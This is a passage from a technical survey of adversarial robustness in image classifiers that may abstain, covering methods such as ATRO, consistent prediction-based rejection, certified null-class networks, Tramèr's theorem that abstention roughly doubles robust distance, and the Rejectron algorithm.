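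Handwritten digits were much easier. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, one CARL network labelled 98.4 percent of clean digits correctly, the same share as a network trained adversarially without abstention. The CARL network cut the adversarial error from 8.0 to 3.8 percent and abstained on only 1.4 percent of clean digits.

The null class also served as the "rubbish class" that Goodfellow and colleagues had described. Each of the three CARL networks in the table assigned at least 99.9 percent of pure-noise images to the null class, although none had been trained on such images.

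### A fixed price for every refusal

CARL does not penalise refusing an altered image, even one that it could have labelled correctly. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) applies the same penalty c to every refusal, whether the input is clean or altered. A wrong label has a penalty of 1 and a correct label has none. For tasks with two classes, c lies between 0 and 1/2. If c were 0, the system could refuse every input without penalty, and if c were 1/2 or more, it would do at least as well by guessing. With c = 0.3, abstaining has the lower expected penalty when the chance of a wrong label exceeds 30 percent.

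ATRO (adversarial training with a rejection option) trains one function, f, to choose the label and another, r, to decide when to abstain. The classifier abstains on an input x when r(x) ≤ 0. Training minimises the highest loss that any permitted alteration of the input can cause. The simulated attacker therefore gains 1 by causing a wrong label and c by forcing an abstention, whereas CARL's attacker gains nothing by forcing one.

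For linear models, a formula gives the worst alteration, so training doesn't need to search for it. Kato and colleagues tested such models on several small data sets with two classes. On the *australian* data set, ordinary adversarial training had an error of 23.7 percent under an attack of size 0.01. ATRO had an error of 13.1 percent with c = 0.2, while rejecting 15.1 percent of inputs, and 18.3 percent with c = 0.4, while rejecting 1.1 percent. These error figures probably count each rejection as a fraction c of an error, because on another data set ATRO's error at c = 0.2 was 7.9 percent, a fifth of its 39.7 percent rejection rate.

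When the attack on *australian* was ten times larger, the error rose to 55.3 percent for every method. The higher error is not surprising, because the researchers had trained these models against much smaller changes, of 0.001. But the rejection rate also fell to zero, so nothing would have reached a reviewer.

On images, Kato and colleagues compared ATRO with a network that could reject inputs but had not been trained against attacks. The task was to tell airplanes from everything else in CIFAR-10, with c = 0.3. At ε = 8/255, ATRO cut the error under attack from 32.7 to 16.7 percent. It raised the error on clean photographs from 3.8 to 4.0 percent and the false refusal rate from 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

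This result is weaker than it looks. Only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show airplanes, so if the test kept that proportion, a program that always answered "not an airplane" would be wrong 10 percent of the time, and no attack could raise that error rate. The attack also targeted a wrong class picked at random, while a real attacker would choose the easiest one.

Kato and colleagues also applied their training method to SelectiveNet, an existing design that learns to label and reject in one network. At 8/255, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.7 to 46.8 percent. But the error on clean photographs rose from 3.3 to 8.0 percent, and the network rejected 20.8 percent of them. The researchers don't give results for adversarial training without rejection on either image test, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from abstaining.

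### Checking several layers of the network

In *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020) tested their abstention rule against an informed attacker but did not train it on attacks. A deep network processes an image in a series of layers, each producing a new description of it. By the last layer, even a slightly altered image can look just like a genuine member of the wrong class, but earlier layers may still show something unusual.

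Deep neural rejection therefore trains a separate classifier on the descriptions from each of three layers, and another to combine their scores. All of them are support vector machines whose scores fall as an input moves away from the training examples, much like the radial basis function network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested. The system abstains if no class scores above a threshold θ, which is the same as adding a null class whose score is always θ. An attacker can't lower that score, as she could with a trained null class, so she has to raise a wrong class's score above it.

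Their attack looks for the altered image x̂ that minimises

s_y(x̂) − max{ s_j(x̂) : j is neither the true class y nor the null class },

where s_j is the combined score of class j. It keeps increasing the lead of the wrong class for as long as the permitted distance allows. Sotgiu and colleagues plot accuracy against a growing perturbation size, and regard a curve that never reaches zero as a likely sign of a weak attack.

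On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack needed larger changes to break deep neural rejection than to break an earlier version that checked only the last layer. The researchers set θ so that each system refused 10 percent of clean images. They also compared deep neural rejection with an undefended network, but not with adversarial training, so the test shows that checking extra layers helps but not whether the method can replace adversarial training.

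### Refusing images that the system could have labelled

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that earlier work did not penalize classifiers for refusing altered inputs. If a self-driving car's classifier refuses a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, even though the classifier could have read the sign. They include ATRO in this criticism, which is not quite fair, since ATRO's training loss does penalize such refusals. But the penalty is the same for refusing a barely altered image as for refusing a heavily altered one.

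Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, uses softened labels to teach a network to have low confidence on attacked images. The network then rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.4. The network did well by the usual measures, with a false refusal rate of 1.82 percent and a robust risk with detection of 24.5 percent. But for 99.3 percent of the digits, they found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel that made the network abstain.

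To count such refusals, they define a rejection loss ℓ(r), the cost of refusing an image that someone has altered by a distance r. It never increases with r, because a heavily altered image is harder to label and refusing it is more reasonable. They use two forms:

- The step loss is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

A wrong label incurs a loss of 1 at any distance. The total robust loss is the highest loss an attacker can cause on each input within distance ε, averaged over all inputs.

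Suppose ε = 8/255 and a system labels a photograph correctly, never mislabels an altered version of it, but begins to abstain at a distance of 2/255. The photograph adds nothing to the robust risk with detection. Its ramp loss with t = 2 is (1 − 1/4)² = 0.56. Its step loss with α₀ = 0.05 is zero, because only abstentions within 0.4/255 count.

An operator may not know in advance how much loss to assign to a refusal, since that depends partly on what a human review costs. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend counting, for each α from 0 to 1, the images that the system mislabels at some distance up to ε or refuses at some distance up to αε, and plotting the results as a curve. At α = 0 this is the robust risk with detection, and at α = 1 every refusal counts as a failure. The operator can later calculate the total robust loss from this curve, whatever loss they assign to a refusal.

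### Rejection by consistent prediction

Chen and colleagues' method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is essentially Laidlaw and Feizi's border rule. The system labels an image, then runs PGD to look for a different label within a small distance, the consistency radius. If it finds one, it abstains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that others had the idea before, but say their paper is the first to test it systematically against strong attacks designed for it.

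They chose a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on CIFAR-10, so that the system would refuse about 1 percent of the MNIST digits and about 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs that it would otherwise label correctly.

A larger radius prevents more wrong labels but makes more images easy to push into abstention. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker must move the image at least one radius past the border, which leaves less of her allowed distance for reaching it. To force an abstention, she only has to move the image to within one radius of the border.

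CPR is hard to attack because its check is itself a search, with no simple formula for how the result depends on the image. Chen and colleagues designed attacks that run the real check but choose how to change the image as if the check left it unchanged. One attack looks for an image that gets the same wrong label with high confidence before and after the check. Others try to make the classifier abstain, for example by lowering the network's confidence. They combined these with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and counted the defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeded.

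The table gives the best total robust loss in each group, with α₀ = 0.05 for the step loss and t = 2 for the ramp loss. For a system that never abstains, both losses equal its ordinary error under attack. All the networks were trained against changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the two sets of photographs, so their training did not include the larger changes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers from Google Street View.

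| Images and perturbation size | No abstention | Other abstaining methods, step loss | CPR, step loss | Other abstaining methods, ramp loss | CPR, ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.097 | 0.955 | 0.187 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.390 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
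| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.438 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Chen and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 results as a reduction of at least 7.3 percent. This is the relative fall from 0.849 to 0.787 in the bottom row, which leaves an attacker with most of her success. At the perturbation size used in training, the reduction was at least 12.8 percent.

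The gain on MNIST at 0.4 is huge because the attacker must end up 0.1 beyond the border, which leaves her only about 0.3 to reach it, and the network was trained to resist changes of exactly that size. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the check leaves her about 14.6/255, still far more than the 8/255 used in training. CPR therefore extends the protection of adversarial training by roughly the consistency radius, and cannot make up for a network that resists little to begin with.

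In one row, MNIST at 0.3, CPR did worse than a network that never abstains. Its ramp loss was 0.130, compared with 0.107 for the other network, because CPR abstained on many altered digits that plain adversarial training labels correctly.

### How the methods compare on photographs

Chen and colleagues also trained and attacked several earlier methods themselves. The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. The percentages of correctly labelled photographs are out of all clean photographs, including those the system refused.

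| Method | Clean photographs labelled correctly | False refusal rate | Robust risk with detection, 8/255 | Robust risk with detection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 0% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 0% | 51.3% | 84.8% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 78.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 84.7% | 9.1% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Coupled rejection | 78.6% | 12.1% | 51.2% | 88.7% |
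| Null class trained against attacks | 86.3% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 80.5% | 9.6% | 43.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES with CPR | 78.0% | 9.6% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

With the confidence threshold, TRADES rejected nearly a tenth of clean photographs, and its robust risk at 8/255 fell by only 1.3 points. CPR rejected the same share and lowered the risk by 8.4 points. TRADES would have mislabelled more than half of the clean photographs that CPR rejected, so some of the time spent reviewing them would be useful.

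Pang, Zhang and colleagues proposed coupled rejection in 2022 to improve on the plain threshold. The ideal signal would be the probability that the network gives to the true label, but the system doesn't know that label in use. The method therefore trains an extra output to estimate a correction, multiplies the network's confidence by it and rejects images with a low product. They proved that the two signals together can separate correct labels from wrong ones. In this test, the method did no better than a plain threshold on an adversarially trained network, which refused 13.0 percent of clean photographs and had a robust risk of 50.0 percent.

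Confidence-calibrated training had the highest risk in the table, although Stutz and colleagues had designed it to withstand attacks unseen in training. The result depended heavily on the attack. When Chen and colleagues used the search from the original work, the robust risk on CIFAR-10 was 56.3 percent at 8/255 and 61.8 percent at 16/255. Their own search, which tried every wrong class and several step sizes, raised these figures to 72.3 and 91.2 percent. The method held up better on MNIST, where their search raised its risk at 0.4 from 14.7 to 24.5 percent, while every other earlier method failed on all digits.

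The trained null class comes from Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021). The network hardly used it on clean photographs, and its robust risk was slightly higher than that of adversarial training alone. However, Chen and colleagues had used a PGD search where the original training calculates a guaranteed bound on the damage that any permitted alteration can do. CARL's null class, also trained with PGD, refused a large share of photographs when λ was high, so a null class does not always go unused.

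CPR's designers made these comparisons themselves, running each experiment once on a small network. As in any such test, the true risks may be higher than measured, especially for CPR, which is the hardest of these systems to search for successful attacks. The designers report that the best adversarially trained models of the time correctly labelled up to about 67 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, a risk of roughly 33 percent without any refusals. CPR could in principle be added to such a model, but they did not try this.

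CPR also makes classification slower. With ten search steps, each photograph takes twelve forward passes through the network instead of one, plus ten backward passes.

CPR's effect on the review queue depends heavily on the images. Without CPR, the TRADES network on MNIST labelled 89.3 percent of digits correctly under every attempted attack with changes of up to 0.3. With CPR, that share fell to 0.4 percent, because an attacker could make the system abstain on nearly all the other digits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share fell only from 48.7 to 45.9 percent.

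## Proofs about small perturbations

An attack can show that a defence fails on an image, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A proof can cover every alteration within a distance ε, including those nobody has tried. The main result of this kind is that a system that may abstain can withstand changes about twice as large as a system that must always give a label. It can withstand even larger changes only if slow computation can make classifiers more robust.

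MNIST digits show where the factor of two comes from. Their pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier without a null class must label that square, and the label will be wrong for at least nine of the ten digits. A classifier with a null class can reject the square instead. But if the attacker may change each pixel by up to 1, she can turn any digit into a genuine example of any other, and the null class no longer helps.

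### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr starts with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A never abstains, and labels 90 percent of photographs correctly whatever changes of up to 4/255 an attacker makes. Defence B may abstain, and has a robust risk with detection of 10 percent at 8/255. Experts would distrust the claim for A, because the best classifier trained without extra data in 2021 reached about 79 percent at that distance. The claim for B is harder to judge, because detection has no comparably long record of results. Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent, except that the conversion produces a system too slow to run.

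He uses "detector" for any classifier that may abstain. Suppose a detector has a clean error of α, counting refusals as errors, and a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. He builds from it a classifier that never abstains, with a clean error of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
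2. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and returns that label.
3. If there is no such image, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, take a clean image x of a 3 on which the detector is robust up to distance ε. It labels x as a 3, and it labels every version within ε as a 3 or refuses it. An attacker now moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector labels x̂, the label must be 3. If it refuses x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

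d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of the original 3, and since the detector did not refuse it, its label is 3. The classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector was robust.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. If one flip turns 000 into 010, the nearest valid message is still 000, but if two flips turn it into 110, the nearest is 111. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

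The construction also shows that a computer could do some of the reviewers' work. If a detector is robust on an image up to ε, then a long enough search could recover the right label for any altered copy within ε/2 that the detector refuses.

However, nobody can run this search exactly on a deep network. There are too many images within ε/2 to try each one, and the detector's output varies too irregularly for any known shortcut to be reliable. One might therefore object that the theorem proves little, since a classifier too slow to use might well be more robust than any practical one.

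Tramèr replies that we know of no way to make a classifier more robust just by giving it more computing time. The construction needs no further training data, and current evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness. Adversarial training can make a network label all the CIFAR-10 training photographs correctly under attack, but it does much worse on new ones. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that robust classifiers need more data however much computing power they have. Tramèr concedes that this evidence is not conclusive. Under his theorem, a strong claim about a detector is as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier, but it could still be true.

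If a limit on classifiers holds regardless of their running time, a similar limit holds for detectors. Suppose that, for some task, every classifier with a clean error of at most α has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε. Then every detector with that clean error has a robust risk with detection of at least β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) This argument does not work for limits that hold only for fast classifiers, because the classifier built from a fast detector is slow.

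### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse starts with a classifier that has a robust risk of β at distance ε/2. Laidlaw and Feizi's border rule, with a threshold of ε/2, turns it into a detector for distance ε. The system abstains if any image within ε/2 of the input gets a different label.

Suppose the classifier gives the right label to everything within ε/2 of a clean image x. The search around x then finds no other label, so the system labels x correctly. Now let x̂ be an altered version within ε of x, and let m be the image halfway between them. Since m lies within ε/2 of x, the classifier labels it correctly. Since m also lies within ε/2 of x̂, the system abstains on x̂ unless the classifier gives x̂ the same label as m. The system therefore never gives x̂ a wrong label.

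Tramèr states this converse for any measure of distance, but the proof requires an image halfway between two others. Averaging the two gives such an image under L∞ or L2 distance, though one may not exist under L0 distance. For example, if two images differ in a single pixel, no image differs from each of them by half a pixel.

Turning a detector into a classifier never lowers clean accuracy, but turning a classifier into a detector lowers it to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The detector refuses or mislabels every clean image for which the classifier gives a wrong label anywhere within that distance. The record classifier of 2021 had 79 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, so a detector built from it for 8/255 would refuse or mislabel up to 21 percent of clean photographs. The original classifier may have labelled most of these correctly.

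The same calculation works for other classifiers. In 2023, Chen and colleagues cited a best accuracy of about 67 percent at 8/255, which would give a detector for 16/255 that fails on about 33 percent of clean photographs. The smaller adversarially trained network they tested had a measured risk of 52.4 percent at 8/255 and 89.2 percent at 16/255. If the system could search exactly within 8/255 of each input, abstention would cut the risk at 16/255 to about 52.4 percent, all of it from clean photographs that the system refuses or mislabels. Their CPR rule, which searched only about 1.4/255 around each input, left the risk at 82.9 percent.

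### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check claims for 14 published detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each claim at distance ε, he looked up or measured how well the best available classifier did at ε/2. In 12 of the 14, the detector's results implied that there is a slow classifier more robust than any known one, though none of the papers had claimed such an advance.

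The table shows six of the claims. They concern the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues and detectors by Raghuram, Miller, Roth, Jha and their respective colleagues. Robust accuracy with detection is 100 percent minus the robust risk with detection.

| Detector | Images | Distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
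| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

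Raghuram and colleagues' claim for MNIST is suspect even without the theorem. A distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often submit a genuine 8 in place of a 3. The researchers tested the detector against attacks designed for it, but those attacks must not have included this substitution. Most of the other designers tested only against fixed attacks.

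The true gaps are probably wider than these figures. For papers that gave separate error rates, Tramèr combined them with his pessimistic rule, which can understate what a paper claimed. He also measured the classifiers' accuracy with attacks, and stronger attacks might lower it. But he chose detectors whose published figures he could convert easily, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for detectors in general.

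The theorem can show that a claim is too good to be true, but it cannot confirm a more modest claim. The noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed this check, even though an informed attack had already defeated it completely.

### Proofs for individual inputs

For each input, a certified defence calculates a guarantee that no change within a stated distance can make the system give a wrong label. Because the guarantee is calculated, it does not depend on how hard anyone searched for an attack.

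Certified classifiers also make the converse construction practical. The system tries to prove that no different label exists near an input, rather than searching for one, and abstains if the proof fails. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, point out that such a check flags every adversarial input in the test set, though it may also flag some clean ones. Their MNIST classifier had a proven error below 5.8 percent for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. By the halfway argument, the same classifier with a check at 0.1 is a detector for changes of up to 0.2, with a robust risk below 5.8 percent, and it would refuse or mislabel fewer than 5.8 percent of clean digits.

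Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, studied a simple way to calculate these guarantees. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could give it, then works out the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose one pixel, a, can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and another, b, between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit that computes 2a − b has a value between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the network next replaces negative values with zero, the method does the same to both ends of the range.

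For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, let c be the midpoints of the incoming ranges and r their half-widths. The outgoing ranges have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the last layer, the program calculates the smallest lead that the true class could have over each other class. If all these leads are positive, no permitted change can alter the label.

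The ranges are usually wider than necessary because the program ignores how the units' values are related. If two units both copy pixel a, their difference is always zero, but their separate ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 allow a difference anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. To get useful guarantees, designers have to train the network to keep these ranges narrow, which usually makes it less accurate.

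### Certifying a network with a null class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, extended the method to a network with a null class. The guarantee now has to allow two acceptable answers. Let Z(x̂)ᵢ be the score of class i for an altered image x̂, y the true class and a the null class. The program must show, for every wrong class k and every x̂ within the permitted distance, that

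max( Z(x̂)_y − Z(x̂)ₖ , Z(x̂)ₐ − Z(x̂)ₖ ) ≥ 0.

In words, either the true class or the null class always scores at least as high as the wrong one.

Checking the true class and the null class separately would miss many safe images. Suppose that for the original image, the true class leads a wrong class by 3 points and the null class trails that wrong class by 1. For the most heavily altered version, the true class trails by 1 and the null class leads by 3. Neither class leads throughout, but the average of their leads is 1 at both ends, and if the scores change at a steady rate, it is 1 everywhere in between. Since the average is always positive, at least one of the leads must be too, so the wrong class never wins. The program searches for the weighted average that gives the best guarantee.

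In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) added more null classes. In their example, each input is a single number, with real data clustered around 0 and adversarial inputs around −10 and 10. One linear null class can cover only one side and leaves an error of about 34 percent, while two null classes cut the error to below 10 percent. An extra layer could let one null class cover both sides, but it would also widen the ranges.

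Adding more null classes does not automatically help. In ordinary training, several of them tended to cover the same images, and on CIFAR-10 a small network did worse with ten null classes than with one. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore added a penalty for null classes that the network hardly uses.

The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10. The proven error is the share of photographs for which the program could not rule out a wrong label. The methods CROWN and β-CROWN calculate narrower ranges. The researchers used β-CROWN only to check the finished network, because it is too slow for training.

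| Network | Clean error, 8/255 | Proven error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Proven error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention, interval bounds | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| No abstention, interval bounds with CROWN | 54.02% | 66.94% | 66.06% | 76.80% |
| One null class | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several null classes, interval bounds | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
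| Several null classes, checked with β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

These guarantees reduce accuracy on clean photographs. Every network in the table refuses or mislabels at least half of them, while the adversarially trained network of Chen and colleagues, which had no guarantee, labelled 84.8 percent correctly. Training for the guarantees also took 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, and Baharlouei and colleagues describe such training as still limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

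### How closely certified results fit the theorem

The network with one null class has a proven error of 67.92 percent at 16/255, about the same as the 66.94 percent of the CROWN network without abstention at 8/255. Tramèr found a similar match at 8/255. The best certified classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 39 percent at 4/255, so the converse theorem gives a slow detector with 39 percent at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had achieved about 37 percent with a fast detector.

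The theorem did not require so close a match. Unlimited computing time certainly helps with certification, since a program could in principle check every image within the permitted distance. A certified detector could therefore have done much better than the theorem would lead us to expect without implying any surprising classifier. Tramèr takes the match as further evidence that, with current techniques, abstaining doubles the distance and does little more.

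The match is less exact than it looks, because the two sides count refusals differently. In the bottom row of the table, the proven error at 16/255 is 62.81 percent, below the clean error of 66.25 percent. The robust risk with detection could not fall below the clean error, because it counts every refused clean image as a failure. Under the condition the program checks, a refusal is acceptable even on an unaltered image. Baharlouei and colleagues describe the same condition for the network with one null class, so that network's robust accuracy on Tramèr's measure may be lower than 37 percent.

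For the same reason, the newer results do not show that several null classes beat the theorem. With β-CROWN, their proven error at 8/255 corresponds to 42.45 percent accuracy, above Tramèr's 39 percent. But the same network had 38.55 percent with interval bounds alone, so the gain came from a better check. A better check might raise the certified classifier's figure too.

### Refusing more with the same classifier

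Tramèr's theorem compares the best systems of two kinds. An operator who already has a classifier faces the narrower choice of how much of the input space to refuse. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that this choice involves a trade-off wherever the refused region lies.

The analysis covers two classes with a fixed boundary between them. The nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system mislabels or refuses, and the adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it mislabels without refusing. If the operator adds inputs to the refused region without removing any, the nominal error rises and the adversarial error falls.

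The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. An unaltered input in the added region becomes a new nominal error if the classifier would otherwise have labelled it correctly. An altered input in that region stops counting as an adversarial error if the classifier would otherwise have labelled it wrongly. No other inputs change status.

Al Makdah and colleagues give an example with one measurement per input and two equally common classes. The measurement follows an exponential distribution in each class, with an average of 0.67 in one and 2 in the other. The attacker moves the averages closer together, to 0.83 and 1.43. Without abstention, the best boundary, at about 1.1, gives a nominal error of 31 percent and an adversarial error of 40 percent. If the system refuses to classify inputs within 0.5 of the boundary, their formulas give a nominal error of 48 percent and an adversarial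 error of 24 percent. They also observed this trade-off on MNIST when they raised a confidence threshold on four classifiers.

The theorem is narrower than "wherever the refused region lies" suggests, because the nominal error rises only if legitimate inputs occur in the added region. The designers of null classes hoped to refuse the empty space between classes, where no legitimate inputs occur, and the proof does not rule out doing so without raising the nominal error. It also does not compare regions that only partly overlap. A well-placed region can have both errors lower than a badly placed one, and the researchers' example shows that placement matters.

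The attacker in the theorem also doesn't respond to the defence, since the altered inputs keep the same distribution when the refused region grows. An informed attacker would move her inputs outside the refused region. Extending the region can't help her, because it only removes options, but she may have enough left that the adversarial error doesn't fall at all. The operator would then refuse more legitimate inputs without reducing that error, much as happened when Carlini and Wagner attacked the outlier class on photographs.

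### What the proofs leave open

Doubling the distance can be worthwhile. In the records cited above, a classifier that must always answer gets about 67 percent of photographs right at 8/255. If the search were exact, the best 2021 classifier at 4/255 would give a detector that scores 79 percent at 8/255. That detector would gain roughly 12 points but refuse or mislabel up to 21 percent of clean photographs. Tramèr concludes that abstention does not help robustness, "or at least, not much", which is fair to the published claims he examined but rather dismissive of a gain of this size.

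The theorem also does not account for running time, so it does not rule out a fast detector that is more useful than any fast classifier. Tramèr leaves open whether a fast detector can yield a fast classifier, but considers it implausible, at least with his construction. The gains that Chen and colleagues measured for CPR are consistent with the theorem. Their best version had a risk of 42.9 percent at 8/255, which implies a slow classifier with 57.1 percent accuracy at 4/255, well below the 2021 record.

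*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) does take computing effort into account, for a related question. It compares a defence that publishes a model and flags suspicious inputs with one that also works out its own answer to each input. For classification, the first can imitate the second using roughly as much compute as the second needs for training and use combined. During training, a secret coin toss decides whether the first flags the inputs that the second flags or those on which the second's answer differs from the published model's. The imitation distinguishes attacks half as well as the second defence. This works because an input has only one correct label, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. The argument fails for systems that generate text or images, where two different answers can both be right. Since both defences may flag inputs, the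 result does not settle whether abstaining is easier than always answering.

Tramèr's proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks have no such measure. For example, a sticker on a road sign completely changes a small patch of the image. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one patch of twice the size, so the step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε fails. Any guarantee that assumes the attacker starts from a clean image and changes it by a limited amount also does not cover entirely new images, which the bird-or-bicycle contest allows.

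## Proofs about arbitrary hostile inputs

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who get explicit pictures past a content filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them.

One branch of learning theory therefore lets the attacker submit any input. It replaces the limit on distance with the assumptions that ordinary inputs come from one fixed source and that the correct labels follow a rule from a known family. The learner, the program that works out the rule from examples, should make few mistakes on the inputs it labels, including hostile ones, and seldom abstain on ordinary ones.

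No learner that must always answer can offer a guarantee against arbitrary inputs, because it can only guess when an input is unlike anything in the training data. If it errs on a single input, an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly. Abstaining is less essential against small perturbations, where it roughly doubles the size of the perturbation that a system can withstand. For arbitrary inputs, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the only alternative to abstaining, which is to assume something about how the new inputs relate to the old ones.

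### Measuring how flexible a family of rules is

The guarantees depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family. A family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some rule in the family produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Thresholds on a line are a simple family of rules. Each rule labels a number 1 if it is at or above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Thresholds shatter any single number, because the cut-off can lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter two numbers, because no threshold labels the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which assign 1 to everything between two end points and 0 to everything else, have a VC dimension of 2. They cannot shatter three numbers, because no interval contains the outer two but not the middle one.

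### Judging a whole batch at once

Goldwasser and colleagues study a learner that receives its test inputs in one batch. The learner first fits a rule h to n ordinary labelled training examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the learner's program then takes n fresh ordinary inputs and replaces any number of them with anything she likes. The learner uses the resulting unlabelled batch to decide which inputs to refuse.

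The learner needs to see the whole batch of test inputs. Suppose the true rule is an interval, but every training example has the label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples, and refusing all the gaps would mean refusing nearly every new input. With the whole batch, the learner can count the test inputs in each gap, refuse the gaps that contain more than k, and answer 0 everywhere else. Since the interval fits inside a single gap, the learner makes at most k mistakes.

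Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other families:

1. It finds a rule h that labels every training example correctly.
2. Among all the rules that agree with h on the training examples, it finds the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, it refuses every input on which c and h differ and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops and labels the remaining inputs with h.

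The true rule also fits the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h still mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on all those inputs, and the algorithm would not stop. False refusals are rare because the algorithm never refuses a training example, and a region that contains none of the first n ordinary inputs is unlikely to contain many of the next n.

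For a family with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the learner mislabels and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses are both at most

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂ (1/δ).

With d = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1 percent, ε* is about 5.4 percent. The learner could therefore make up to 540 mistakes in a batch of 10,000, so the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who needs to get only one picture through. Choosing a smaller ε lowers the limit on mistakes but raises the limit on false refusals. If mistakes are limited to 1 percent, the proof allows up to 29 percent false refusals.

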